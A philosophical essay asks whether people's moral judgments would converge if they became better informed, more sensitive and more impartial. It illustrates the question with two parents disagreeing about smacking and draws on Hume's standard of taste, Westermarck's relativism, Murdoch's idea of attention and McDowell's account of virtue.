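# Would moral judgments converge if people saw more clearly and understood more?

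## What the claim says

People who disagree about a moral question often think the other side would agree with them if it knew more, felt with more sensitivity or thought for longer. Asking people what they think now isn't enough to check this, because the claim is about what they would think if they changed in these ways.

Suppose two parents, Ruth and Colin, have a four-year-old who has run into the road for the third time in a week. Colin thinks it is permissible to smack the child on the legs to put a stop to it. Ruth thinks smacking a child is wrong, even in this case. Each thinks the other is missing something. Ruth believes Colin is mistaken about the long-term effects of smacking, and has never properly imagined being a child who is hit by the same person they run to when hurt. Colin believes Ruth gives too much weight to a second's pain, and that she would see nothing cruel in a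 smack if she had grown up in a house like his, where it came rarely and never in anger.

Both of them treat the quarrel as more than a difference in taste. They assume something close to the principle in the National Academies' *Moral Epistemology* that if a moral question has an answer, it should be available to anyone who knows the situation. Yet each expects the other to be the one to discover it. The anthropologist and philosopher Westermarck describes this habit in *Ethics Are Relative*, where he observes that people commonly imagine a developed moral consciousness as one much like their own.

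### Three claims in one

When Ruth tells Colin that he would agree with her if he really thought about it, she is asserting three things. The first is that his present judgment falls short of the insight he could reach, which is the unexhausted-capacity claim. The second is that better insight would bring his judgment nearer to hers. This is an instance of the convergence claim, the claim that different people's moral judgments would come closer together under idealisation, which is the imagined improvement of a judge, for example by adding knowledge, imagination, impartiality or reflection. The third is that the judgment he would then reach ought to guide or correct the one he holds now, which is the authority claim.

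The unexhausted-capacity claim is the easiest to believe, and a person can have grounds for it without looking at anyone else's opinions. The philosopher Catherine Wilson knows that she has often put the comfort of her Present Self before the interests of her Future Self, in ways she later recognised as wrong. She reasons that concern for other people is like concern for one's Future Self, so she can assume that she has often put her own narrow interests before the needs of strangers too. The inference is only as good as the likeness between a stranger and one's Future Self, which an egoist would dispute. But most people can find some past judgment of their own that they now think blind, and they probably still make some judgments that are blind in the same way.

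People's moral judgment can improve without their judgments converging. Suppose two twenty-year-old friends have equally vague views about what grown children owe their parents. One spends the next thirty years nursing old people, while the other helps people get away from families that had taken over their lives. At fifty, each notices things that neither could have noticed at twenty, and each makes finer distinctions when judging particular cases. They also disagree much more than they used to, for example about whether a daughter may leave a demanding father to the care of strangers. They might agree if each also had the other's thirty years of experience, but to assume they would is to assume the convergence claim, which still needs support.

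The two friends' disagreement may also arise within one person. Strawson (1961), in *Social Morality and Individual Ideal*, observed that the same person may be drawn at different times to sharply opposed pictures of how to live, depending on age, experience, current reading and even physical state. An idealisation would remove some of these influences, such as a headache, because they don't improve anyone's thinking, but it would keep experience and reading. If those can move one person from an ideal to its opposite and back, more of them might not lead that person to a settled view, let alone lead everyone to the same one.

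Another reason convergence does not establish authority is that the causes of people's agreement may give nobody else a reason to join them. In *Convergence in Plan*, Schroeder (2018) points out that for most of human history people agreed that they owed less to those far away than to those nearby. He thinks this view is almost certainly false, and he sketches an evolutionary explanation of why it was so common: in small hunter-gatherer societies, helping one's neighbours brought benefits and helping the distant needy did not. This explains the agreement but does not make the view any more attractive.

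Those people were not idealised judges. But suppose the same inheritance would survive any amount of information and calm reflection, so that every fully informed human being would still feel less obligated to distant strangers. The convergence claim would then be true on this question. Someone who now thinks that distance makes no difference could still ask why a fact about how human beings are built should change her mind. Answering her requires a further premise, either that the improved judges agree because they have found something out, or that the view she would hold after improvement has an authority for her that her present view lacks.

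The authority claim can also stand without convergence. Ruth might think she should live by the judgment she would reach after full reflection, while accepting that Colin's reflection would lead him to a different one. There is some dependence in the other direction. The convergence claim suggests that somebody has not yet seen everything, since two judgments cannot come closer unless at least one of them changes. But this suggestion is weak, because an idealised judge may have more knowledge than any human could hold, and then the change would not show what judgments Ruth or Colin could actually reach.

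### How much agreement

The strongest form of the convergence claim covers every person and every question. Davis, in *An Alternative to Relativism*, states it roughly this way, as the assumption that under ideal conditions we would all converge on the truth about a moral belief. One clear-headed, well-informed dissenter would refute it. A claim about most people could still be true if such a dissenter existed, but it is harder to use in an argument, because Ruth can't be sure that Colin isn't one of the exceptions.

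Whether one can defend the universal version of the claim depends on what would produce the agreement. Schroeder separates explanations that guarantee convergence from those that account only for a tendency. The meanings of words can guarantee it when they commit every rational thinker to a view, as with truths of logic. He thinks they don't guarantee agreement even that torturing someone for fun is wrong, since people who deny this are, in his view, evil but not making a linguistic mistake. Evolution, upbringing and popular novels can explain why such people are rare, but not why they couldn't exist. If he is right, anyone who defends universal agreement on substantive moral questions needs a guarantee that doesn't come from the meanings of moral words.

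The range of questions matters as much as the range of people. Some moral views already command near-universal agreement, at least among ethicists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives as examples that pain is bad and that parents have a responsibility to look after their children. A convergence claim limited to such views would be easy to defend but nearly uninformative. Ruth and Colin both accept that parents must look after their children, and this has not settled their disagreement. The interesting claim concerns contested questions, such as capital punishment or meat-eating, and it can reasonably allow exceptions so long as they are marginal. Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, similarly remarks that a single irresoluble dispute over whether to give 20 or 30 per cent of one's salary to charity would not undermine the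 idea that there are moral facts.

Some philosophers allow that certain moral questions have no determinate answer, because the terms are vague or the values at stake cannot be compared. On those questions, improved judges would have no answer to converge on. The objection to relying too heavily on this idea is that competent inquirers would probably notice the indeterminacy and stop holding firm opinions, yet they still hold firm opinions on the most fiercely disputed questions.

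Judgments can also move closer without becoming identical. After a year of reading and talking, Colin might give up smacking in anger, smacking with an object and smacking a child too young to understand, but still defend the light smack at the roadside. Ruth might stop thinking him cruel, though she still thinks he is wrong. They would be much closer but would not have settled their original question.

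Convergence could mean agreement about concrete cases or about general principles. Westermarck noticed that moralists who contradict one another about the ultimate end of conduct agree to a surprising extent about concrete cases. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of three families of moral theory lead to the same principles: Kantian ethics, based on principles everyone could rationally will; consequentialism, based on how well things go; and contractualism, based on principles nobody could reasonably reject. He compared their defenders to climbers on different sides of one mountain.

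Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, grants Parfit that moral theories could agree about which acts are wrong, but argues that they could still disagree about why. A consequentialist thinks that right acts are right because they bring about the best outcomes, while a Kantian thinks that they are right because one can will their maxims as universal laws. Someone deciding what to do may need only agreement in verdicts. That agreement is much less satisfactory for someone who offers convergence as evidence of a moral truth, because the theories still give incompatible accounts of what that truth consists in. Parfit was also comparing perfected theories, so showing that people would converge requires a further argument.

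Agreement in feeling is distinct from agreement in verdicts or reasons. Ruth and Colin may both flinch at a raised hand, though only one of them thinks the smack is justified. Or they may come to agree that it is wrong, and for the same reason, while Ruth is indignant and Colin is merely persuaded.

### Agreement of other kinds

Current agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for convergence. The old consensus about distant strangers shows that a consensus can form with little insight. Current disagreement is equally weak evidence, because the people who disagree are seldom well placed to judge and some disagreements are only apparent. If one society accepts polygamy and another condemns it, both may be applying the same principle to different conditions of life.

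Compromise also differs from convergence. Ruth and Colin may settle on a rule that nobody smacks anybody and that a child who runs into the road goes straight home. The rule might work well for years while each still thinks the other mistaken. Sometimes people care more about having a common rule than about which rule it is. Hassan, following the philosopher Richard Joyce, compares this to a football team choosing the colour of its kit, where red and blue are equally good as long as everybody wears the same. He thinks communities may come to share moral views partly for the sake of cohesion. Where that happens, people first adopt a view to fit in and later come to believe it, which from outside looks just like convergence.

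Pressure and persuasion can do the same thing faster. Hassan describes several "arational" routes to agreement, meaning ones that do not involve rational debate about what is true. A skilled speaker can persuade people with a bad argument, and an attractive speaker may win more agreement than the argument justifies. Rulers can also give people a financial motive to agree. Non-Muslims living under Islamic rule from the seventh century onwards owed a special tax, which gave them a reason to adopt their rulers' outlook, and later generations could then absorb that outlook as their own. Hassan also cites an experiment, published by Muzafer Sherif in 1936, in which people in a dark room watched a spot of light that appeared to move. They at first saw very different movements, but their descriptions became more alike once they had to give them aloud in a group.

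Hassan attributes this to fear of standing out, which is one explanation. But a person who cannot make out a faint light also has some reason to treat other people's reports as evidence, so moving towards the group is partly sensible. Moral persuasion is similar. A novel or a photograph may change someone's mind by trickery, or by showing him something he had avoided looking at. The convergence claim should therefore include some changes of mind that argument did not produce. A more useful test is whether the person would keep his new view after learning how he came to hold it. Colin would probably give up his new view of smacking if he discovered that he had adopted it to please his mother-in-law.

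### Beliefs, feelings and moral truth

A moral sentiment, a notion central to David Hume's ethics, is a feeling of approval or disapproval towards conduct or character, as distinct from liking or self-interest. Westermarck likewise traced moral norms to emotions that are general and disinterested. If Colin dislikes his neighbour smacking a child because he can hear the crying through the wall, his dislike is not a moral sentiment. It would be one if he disapproved just as much of a stranger doing it out of earshot.

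Philosophers disagree about how such feelings relate to moral judgments. Cognitivists hold that a moral judgment is a belief, true or false like any other. On that view Ruth and Colin contradict each other, and at least one of them is mistaken. Non-cognitivists hold that a moral judgment is an attitude, more like a desire or a plan, and that the two parents clash because they can't both get what they want. Convergence makes sense on either view. Ruth and Colin would come to believe the same thing if cognitivists are right, or to want compatible things if non-cognitivists are.

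Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or feels. It goes further than cognitivism, the view that moral judgments are beliefs, since a cognitivist could hold that all those beliefs are false. Realism alone doesn't imply that moral judgments would converge, because people might be badly equipped to find the moral truths. But most realists also think people can come to know at least some of these truths, and lasting disagreement under good conditions would be some evidence against that combined view.

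The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines the main philosophical form of relativism as the view that the truth or justification of moral judgments is relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. "Polygamy is wrong" may then be true relative to one society and false relative to another. This goes beyond the observation that societies disagree, which a realist can accept. A cruder view, on which each speaker merely reports a personal attitude, faces a well-known objection. Ruth would be reporting that she disapproves of smacking and Colin that he does not, so both reports would be true and the two would not be disagreeing. Relativists have more careful accounts of what the parties disagree about. Most relativists argue from the premise that reason cannot always settle fundamental moral disputes, so their argument is weaker if the convergence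 claim is true, at least in its stronger forms.

A radical disagreement is a moral disagreement that would persist in the best conditions for judging. Davis, who calls such disagreements "deep", sets strict conditions. Everyone involved must be aware of every relevant consideration, reason well, forget nothing and weigh evidence without bias, and they must all know for certain that this is true of everyone. Davis argues that we can accept radical disagreements, and so reject the convergence claim, while still holding that moral judgments are true or false and that their truth is not relative. On his view, two flawless judges could disagree about a moral question even though at least one of them was mistaken, in a special sense of "mistaken". He thinks this is possible because moral truth depends partly on the norms that govern moral assertion, and people can disagree about those norms without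 lacking information or making a logical error.

How much actual disagreement is radical is largely an empirical question, but it is hard to test because philosophers have not settled which influences count as shortcomings. Ignorance and bad logic plainly do. Emotion is disputed, since many philosophers think it distorts judgment while others think it can help people see what matters. Ruth would say that Colin is cool about the smack because he hasn't taken in what it is like for the child, and Colin would say that her distress stops her from thinking straight.

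## How moral perception can be refined

If Ruth's distress at the smack helps her see something that Colin misses, then feelings can be better or worse at helping people see, and people may be able to train them as a musician trains an ear. Yet Colin's calm can't be false, since it doesn't state anything. Hume describes this difficulty in *Of the Standard of Taste*, his 1757 essay on judging poetry and the other arts. An opinion refers to something beyond the person who holds it, so among a thousand different opinions on one subject, only one is true. A feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so on this view a thousand people can have different feelings about one poem and all be right.

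Hume saw some merit in the view that all tastes are equal, but he pointed out that nobody holds to it consistently. Anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal would seem as foolish as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife. People treat tastes as equal only when the things they are comparing are fairly close in merit.

On this account, one feeling is worse than another because of how it came about. A man with a fever doesn't trust his palate, because the taste in his mouth, though real, is due more to the fever than to the soup. A feeling about a poem or an act can likewise come from half-attention, envy of the author or a mistaken idea of what is going on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* stresses that Hume's standard has to explain why some critics' sentiments are better than others', and that this doesn't make any of them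 true or false. It quotes his remark in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* that argument and reflection can often correct a "false relish", and that our sense of moral beauty needs much of this help.

Thinking can correct a feeling because most feelings respond to what a person thinks is happening. Suppose Colin sees a stranger smack a boy in a supermarket and thinks little of it. Then the cashier tells him that the same man broke the boy's arm last month. Colin now sees the smack as a different act, and his feeling changes without his having to deduce that he should be alarmed.

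Some critics of Hume's ethics, including the philosopher Philippa Foot in 1966, have objected that if feeling alone makes things good or bad, it is hard to see what entitles one person's feeling to correct another's. The supermarket case suggests a partial answer. Colin would rather rely on what he feels after hearing about the arm than on what he felt before, so nobody has to impose the correction on him. This answer works much less well when two people disagree about what would count as an improvement, as Ruth and Colin do about her distress.

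### The key with the leather thong

To explain what a finer sensibility is, Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote*. The squire Sancho Panza boasts that judgment in wine runs in his family. Two of his relatives were once asked their opinion of a cask that everybody expected to be excellent. The first said the wine was good apart from a slight taste of leather. The second also said it was good, but he could taste iron. Everyone laughed at them both, but when they emptied the cask, they found an old key with a leather thong tied to it at the bottom.

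Hume calls the two men's ability delicacy. Their senses were so fine that nothing escaped them, and so exact that they could pick out every ingredient. They would have tasted just as well if no one had emptied the cask and found the key, but they could not have silenced the people who were laughing.

The two experts in this story differed from each other as well as from the crowd. Each noticed something the other had missed, and if they had compared notes before anyone found the key, each might have suspected the other of imagining things. Everyone agreed only once the key was found at the bottom of the cask. Someone who hopes that finer moral perception will produce agreement therefore needs something in morals that can confirm what people perceive, as the key did.

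In criticism, Hume replaces the key with a general rule drawn from works that have long pleased people. He thinks that if we illustrate the rule with passages whose effect a bad critic admits he feels, and then show him that it also covers the passage that left him cold, he must conclude that the fault lies in himself. Ruth could try this on Colin. He agrees that it is cruel to hit a frightened dog, and a four-year-old who has just heard a car brake beside her is frightened too. If he feels nothing in the second case, he has some reason to distrust his reaction. But he may reply that the rule doesn't carry over, because he can tell a child, unlike a dog, what the smack was for. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, thinks Hume's "must" is too strong even for art. A badly proportioned hand may be a blemish in a Caravaggio without being one in a cubist painting.

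Delicacy is the first of five qualities that Hume thinks a good critic needs. The second is practice, because a first look is hurried and the feeling it produces is confused, while a practised critic can tell which part of a work produces which effect. The third is comparison. A person who has only seen crude paintings will admire a crude painting, and in the same way someone who grew up among daily beatings may honestly find a light smack gentle. The fourth is freedom from prejudice, by which Hume means forgetting that one is the author's friend or rival and judging the work from the position of the audience it was made for. The last is good sense, the ability to grasp how the parts of a work fit together and what the work is for.

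Windsor points out that only delicacy belongs to taste itself. Practice and comparison are ways of improving it, while good sense and freedom from prejudice are virtues of reason that a person could have without any experience of poetry. If so, people refine their feelings largely through practice, comparison and better reasoning.

For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of critics who have all five qualities. He admits that such critics are rare and that people will argue about who they are, but he thinks this is a question of fact, like any other question about somebody's abilities. Later philosophers replaced his human critics with an ideal observer, a hypothetical judge with full knowledge, vivid imagination and no partiality.

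Many readers have suspected that Hume's account is circular, defining good art as what good critics approve and good critics as the people who approve good art. Windsor argues that Hume avoids this circularity by appealing to the test of time. Homer pleased audiences in Athens and Rome and still pleased audiences in Paris and London two thousand years later, and we can recognise this without first showing that those audiences had good taste. Critics can draw rules from works like his, and those rules then help to show whose taste is delicate. Windsor grants that the test is imperfect. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and was not rediscovered until the early twentieth.

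The test of time has a much worse record in morals. Slavery had defenders in many countries over many centuries. So did the view that people owe less to those far away, which Schroeder thinks is almost certainly false. Hume trusted lasting admiration because envy and fashion die with the people they influence. But a slave-owner's heirs inherit his interest in owning slaves along with his estate. A moral custom can therefore please people for generations because they benefit from it, which ought to disqualify them as judges of it.

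### Blameless differences

Hume expects some differences to remain even among good critics, and he traces them to two blameless sources, temperament and the manners of an age or country. A reader chooses a favourite author as he chooses a friend, for likeness of character, and may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. As for manners, modern readers need effort to accept princesses who carry water from the spring, and a French or English audience soon tires of a Roman comedy in which the heroine never appears on stage. No standard can settle such differences, even between two excellent critics. But they mainly affect how much a person admires something, and a lover of Ovid who thought Horace worthless would be a poor critic.

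Hume is less lenient about morals than about customs. He thinks readers should excuse ancient poets for showing princesses carrying water, but that a poem has a real flaw if it describes vicious conduct without marking it as vicious. He finds this lack of humanity even in Homer, whose heroes are too rough for him to care about. He writes of such attitudes, "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments."

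Hume gives a psychological reason why a reader "cannot" share moral sentiments he condemns. Speculative opinions change constantly, and a son seldom keeps his father's system, so a reader can temporarily accept an old theology and enjoy the poetry built on it. But approving of what one has long condemned takes a violent effort. Nor is it "proper" to share such sentiments, Hume adds, because a man who is confident of his moral standard is right to guard it and will not pervert his feelings to oblige a writer.

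Neither consideration shows that the strict reader sees better than the people he condemns. Hume complains that Parisian theatregoers applauded religious hatred in two French tragedies, *Polyeucte* and *Athalie*. Those theatregoers would have needed just as violent an effort to stop applauding, and presumably felt just as confident. Hume himself illustrates the danger of mistaking confidence for clearer sight. He tells critics to put themselves in the position of a work's intended audience, but earlier in the same essay he dismisses the Koran as a "wild and absurd performance" without attempting this.

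A better reason for treating moral differences more severely is that people often can't leave them unresolved. One friend can read Ovid while the other reads Tacitus, but Ruth and Colin's child either gets smacked or doesn't. This explains why moral differences matter more, but it doesn't show that only one of the parties can be seeing clearly. Deciding whether a strange custom is an innocent peculiarity or a lack of humanity also takes moral judgment. Colin would class the rare, calm smacks of his childhood with the princesses at the spring, and Ruth would class them with the brutality of Homer's heroes.

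### Judging from the same place

The critic becomes a better judge by looking more closely at the object. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume describes another kind of correction, which is to change one's point of view. He traces moral approval to sympathy, through which thinking of another person's pleasure or pain makes one feel it too. He says people sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with their countrymen than with foreigners, yet approve of the same good quality equally in China and in England.

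Hume thinks people allow for distance when they judge character, as they do with sight. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but nobody concludes that it has become less beautiful. Similarly, a master may feel more affection for his diligent servant than for Marcus Brutus, the Roman who conspired against Caesar, and still not call the servant more praiseworthy, because he knows he would feel more for Brutus if he were as close to him. To judge a man's character, a person sets aside his own interest and sympathises with those who deal with that man. Hume calls this taking a steady and general point of view.

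For Hume, seeing better means seeing as others do, or at least as others would from the same position, and agreement is part of the purpose. He says that people could not converse on reasonable terms if each described characters only as they appeared to him, and could never agree without some common point of view. Taking up this point of view corrects our sentiments, "or at least" our language where the sentiments are too stubborn to change. Two people who have taken it up may therefore both call a man generous while one of them still strongly dislikes him.

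People can also agree because they share a viewpoint that leaves something out. A merchant's family, clerks and neighbours may all have good reason to love him, while his cheap medicines poison people in a country none of them will ever visit. Everyone who chooses to judge him only by his dealings with people he knows will think well of him, and they will agree because they have left out the people he poisons.

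In *Hume's General Point of View*, Ben-Moshe collects further objections from the scholarly literature. A man may show one side of himself to his family and another to his colleagues, so that spectators who sympathise with different circles reach different verdicts. The people in a circle may be biased. And a spectator's sympathy for them will vary with his distance from them, just as his sympathy for the man did, so the original problem recurs.

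### The Rhine and the Rhône

The general point of view corrects for distance, but two nations may view the same conduct from equally close up and one may still condemn what the other admires. Hume considers such a case in *A Dialogue*, printed with the *Enquiry*. A traveller named Palamedes describes a country called Fourli, whose most admired citizen, Alcheic, has married his sister, courted a male student and killed his own child. Alcheic also joined in stabbing a friend who had once saved his life, and he later hanged himself, an act that was widely applauded. The narrator protests that such manners are hardly compatible with human nature. Palamedes replies that he has been describing the ancient Athenians, and that he added the stabbing from the murder of Caesar.

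The narrator responds in kind by imagining how he would describe French gallantry, duels and convents to the Athenians. He would tell them about a nation where men are proud of their adulteries, where a man will kill his friend over a joke, and where parents lock several children away for life so that another can inherit everything.

Palamedes concludes that fashion and custom are the chief foundation of morals. The narrator answers that the Rhine flows north and the Rhône south, though both rise in the same mountain and are subject to the same gravity, because the ground slopes differently. He then explains the customs in turn. The Athenian father killed his child because he thought that the poverty it would inherit was worse than death. The conspirators wanted to recover public liberty, and they would have changed their minds if anyone had clearly proved to them that assassination had bad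 consequences. Duellists prize courage and fidelity, which people everywhere admire. The narrator maintains that nobody has ever praised a quality except because it was useful or agreeable to its possessor or to other people. People draw different conclusions from these shared principles, and sounder reasoning and wider experience can correct the mistaken ones.

This argument supports the convergence claim well in the case of the assassins, but it is much less persuasive about gallantry. The narrator grants that the French have given up some domestic happiness for easy and lively company between the sexes, and that both ends are good but hard to reconcile. A Frenchman and an Athenian who understood this perfectly and shared every principle could still disagree about how much of one good to give up for the other. The rivers also illustrate this disagreement, though Hume may not have intended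 them to, since the same gravity takes one to the North Sea and the other to the Mediterranean.

Palamedes also objects that some people live by a philosophy or a religion instead of the maxims of common life. Diogenes tried to need nobody and indulged his appetites in public. Pascal kept his dependence on God constantly in view and denied himself innocent pleasures even in private. Each was generally admired in his own age. The narrator replies that these are "artificial" lives, and that an experiment which succeeds in air won't always succeed in a vacuum. He may be right that such lives distort feeling, but he defends the claim that people share moral principles by setting aside those who seem not to share them. That could exclude a great many people, since many take their morals from a religion.

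### Is the critic a model for moral judgment?

The discussion so far has implied that what improves a critic would also improve a moral judge. Scholars disagree about whether Hume thought so.

Ben-Moshe thinks Hume's repeated comparison of moral with aesthetic judgment can help resolve the difficulties with the general point of view. He notes that no single critic can set the standard of taste, which is a joint verdict, and he therefore proposes two stages for moral judgment. First, each spectator sympathises with some of the people affected by the person being judged. Then the spectators talk and reason together, so that one who knows the person's family can learn from one who knows the person's employees, and each can discover their own bias by comparing reactions with the others. The critic is only a partial model for the moral spectator, because few people can become good critics but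 almost anyone can take up the general point of view.

He adds that if the spectators had all the relevant information and no bias, their moral sentiments would concur. The weak point in this convergence claim is the assumption that unbiased people would feel alike. Hume's younger readers who preferred Ovid and older readers who preferred Horace were not biased. If good critics can disagree because of temperament without being at fault, good judges of character might too, with one drawn to prudence and another to gaiety.

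Chamberlain, in *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the "Common Point of View"*, rejects the close analogy that Don Garrett and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord see between Hume's moral standard and the critic's. On his reading, moral approval needs no correcting. Once someone recognises a trait as benevolence, a calm approval follows by habit, and its strength depends only on how much happiness traits of that type generally bring. This explains why people approve of a generous man in a dungeon who can no longer help anyone. Nearness does affect love, gratitude and other violent passions, but adopting the common point of view, at least in the *Enquiry*, just means leaving those passions out when speaking publicly about someone's character.

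Chamberlain concedes that Hume sometimes seems to say in the *Treatise* that we correct our moral sentiments too, but he thinks Hume could not consistently hold both views. Hume's remark in the *Enquiry* about correcting a false relish also seems to count against Chamberlain's reading, since it suggests that moral feeling needs help from argument. Chamberlain could answer that argument first settles what kind of trait we are looking at, and the feeling then follows by itself.

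If Ben-Moshe is right, people come to agree by becoming better judges, whereas on Chamberlain's account they already share the moral responses and would only have to keep their other passions out of the conversation. But on Chamberlain's account, disagreement must then arise when people classify what they see. Ruth and Colin both condemn cruelty and approve of firmness, but they disagree about which of the two a father shows when he smacks his child, and their shared response to cruelty doesn't help them decide.

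Adam Smith, Hume's friend, used the idea of a spectator differently. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), a person judges someone else's conduct by imagining himself in that person's situation and noticing whether he would feel the same. He judges his own conduct by imagining how it would look to a fair and well-informed spectator with no stake in the matter. People first learn to do this from the reactions of those around them, so the imagined spectator is at first modeled on real ones. But Smith insisted that deserving praise is different from getting it, and that a person may appeal from the crowd's verdict to that of the imagined spectator. He also thought that long custom could mislead a whole society. He condemned the Athenian practice of abandoning newborn children, which even the philosophers had accepted. For Smith, then, a person who sees a case better may find that nobody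 around him agrees. He can still hope that they would agree if they were impartial, which is again the claim that moral judgments would converge.

### Seeing someone justly

These writers mostly describe spectators judging people they have no special tie to. The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch was interested in how one person sees another with whom she is already involved. In her essay "The Idea of Perfection", a woman, M, feels that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but common, rather rude and tiresomely childish. M always behaves beautifully to D and hides her opinion. Murdoch then supposes that the young couple have emigrated, or that D has died, so any further change must happen in M's mind. M reflects that she is old-fashioned, possibly a snob and certainly jealous, and she decides to look again. She slowly comes to see D as refreshingly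 simple rather than vulgar, and delightfully young rather than childish.

Murdoch was attacking philosophers who located morality in choices and outward behaviour. By their standards M has done nothing, since she treats D just as she did before. Murdoch thinks M has been morally active the whole time. She calls this activity attention, a word she took from the French philosopher Simone Weil, and means by it looking at another person justly and lovingly. In Hume's terms M has removed a prejudice, but she hasn't gained practice by judging other daughters-in-law or consulted other qualified judges. She has no new information either, but goes over the same memories and sees something different in them.

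The example supports the unexhausted-capacity claim, because M's first judgment fell short of what she could see, and she found this out for herself. Murdoch thought that such work never ends, because we can always see another person more justly. M may be deceiving herself, perhaps because she misses her son and wants to think well of the life he has chosen. Murdoch recognised that this might be hard to tell in a real case, and she supposed that M's motives were love and justice. The story therefore illustrates how a judgment can improve, but it doesn't prove that any particular change of heart is an improvement. Still, most people have experienced something like it, often about a relative.

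The story of M and D gives little support to the convergence claim. Only M changes her view. It presumably moves closer to her son's, but that isn't what makes it better. If M's husband had found D charming from the start because he likes having pretty young women around, M would end up agreeing with a man who had never looked properly. Or suppose that M's sister, who is just as fair-minded, also looks again and realises that D's spontaneity often came at the expense of shyer people. Both sisters might then be seeing D justly, yet they would disagree more than when they both thought her common.

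Murdoch expected something like this. She held that as people's understanding deepens, their words take on meanings that depend on their own history, so one would have to know both M and D to understand fully what M means by calling D simple. But she also believed that there is a real D, whom M gradually comes to see more accurately. M and her sister can therefore look at the same person and correct each other by pointing out what the other has overlooked. This makes them less likely to flatly contradict each other forever, though they may never care equally about what they have both seen.

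The New Republic's *Iris Murdoch*, a review of a biography, notes that Murdoch shared ideas with more conventional philosophers such as Foot and John McDowell, and argues that exploring those ideas fully took a riskier kind of writing than theirs. In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), McDowell describes virtue as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. Suppose a friend is in trouble on the night of a good party. A kind person notices that the friend needs company and doesn't weigh this against the party. While she sees the situation clearly, the party gives her no reason to stay away from her friend. Someone less kind may know all the same facts without seeing them this way.

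McDowell denied that anyone could write down a kind person's knowledge as a set of rules, because applying any such rules mechanically would eventually go wrong. People learn it by growing up among others who have it and by having things pointed out to them. He also compared values to colours, which only creatures with suitable senses can detect. But a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal light, while a danger is something that merits fear, even if everyone present is too drunk to feel afraid. This gives another sense in which a feeling can be better or worse without being true or false, because its object may or may not deserve it.

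For McDowell, seeing a case better means seeing it as a virtuous person does. Two fully virtuous people would agree about what a situation requires, but this is true by definition, since anyone who got it wrong would to that extent fall short of virtue. It doesn't predict that Ruth and Colin will agree once they are better informed and rested. If Colin's upbringing left him insensitive to something, he needs something more like a second upbringing, and he can say the same about Ruth. McDowell accepted that there is no neutral position from which to settle such a disagreement, but he thought people could still improve their moral outlook piece by piece from within, like sailors repairing a ship at sea. Two people who did this might still end up with different outlooks.

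David Wiggins, in "A Sensible Subjectivism?" (1987), described how moral perception might be refined. He thought that some properties and human responses are made for each other, as the funny and amusement are, and that neither can be fully explained without the other. People begin by laughing at various things. They notice what those things have in common and start to criticise one another's laughter, complaining that one joke was merely cruel or that another depended on a silly mistake. Their sense of humour and their idea of what is funny both become more discriminating, and they come to laugh at things that would have meant nothing to them at the start. Wiggins thought that moral responses and the properties paired with them could develop together in the same way.

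When people in a group correct one another like this, learning to see better is partly learning to see as the others do. Someone who never felt inclined to accept the others' corrections would not be taking part. This supports the convergence claim more than Murdoch's example of M, who reflects alone, though Wiggins thought such agreement supports a judgment only when people agree because there is nothing else to think. The process also doesn't push separate groups towards each other, so two nations might each refine their humour for three centuries and end up unable to follow each other's best jokes.

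Ruth and Colin may be in much the same position, since each has learned to make distinctions that the other misses. Ruth's friends say "hit" where Colin's family says "smack", and they have become quick to notice when a small child goes quiet around a parent. Everyone in Colin's family can tell from a father's voice whether he is correcting a child or losing his temper, and after an uncle lost his temper, they did not ask him to mind the children again.

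## Who counts as an enlightened judge

Ruth's friends and Colin's family would probably both say that any perceptive person would agree with them, and both could name perceptive people who do. Westermarck thought that appeals to moral enlightenment usually work this way. In *Ethical Relativity* (1932), he expects ordinary people to say that everybody would judge alike if they knew enough about the case and had a sufficiently developed moral consciousness. In practice, "sufficiently developed" means as developed as their own.

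Westermarck's complaint is about the moral consciousness, since knowledge is easier to check. Ruth and Colin can find out whether Colin has read the research on smacking without first agreeing about smacking, but they can't find out whether his conscience is developed if the only evidence Ruth will accept is that he stops defending the smack. *Westermarck's Ethical Relativism* (Stroup, 1980) quotes a sharper statement of the charge, in which Westermarck calls the phrase "faulty and deceptive". He argues that anyone who means more by it than agreement with himself is assuming that moral judgments are objective while appearing to prove it.

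In *Subjectivism*, a long critical chapter on Westermarck, Brand Blanshard (1961) recounts an answer that the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the young Westermarck in conversation. Sidgwick suggested that some people might be more discerning about morals than others, and noted that nobody doubts Newton just because someone with no training shakes his head at the mathematics. Westermarck replied that in science everyone who studies the subject impartially recognises the same experts, and those experts largely agree, but moral philosophers of equal standing contradict one another even about what they find self-evident. Sidgwick thought he could intuit that pleasure is the only rational ultimate end, while G. E. Moore thought this self-evidently untrue.

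Westermarck's reply suggests a test for any definition of an enlightened judge. People who disagree about the verdict should still be able to agree about who is qualified to give it. Hume believed his definition of a good critic passed this test, because he thought that whether a critic has delicacy or practice is a question of fact.

### Feelings and mistakes

Westermarck's theory of moral judgment led him to think no definition of an enlightened judge could succeed. He held that all moral concepts ultimately rest on emotions, and that objectivity can't come from an emotion because only the belief behind it can be true or false. If Ruth is indignant with a man for a blow somebody else struck, she feels indignation "by mistake". But if she has her facts right and calls Colin's calm unjustified, she means only that she can't share it or wouldn't have felt it in his place.

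A person can accept the charge without accepting this theory. A moral realist still needs a way to recognise people who see moral truths, and may be just as tempted to pick those who agree with him.

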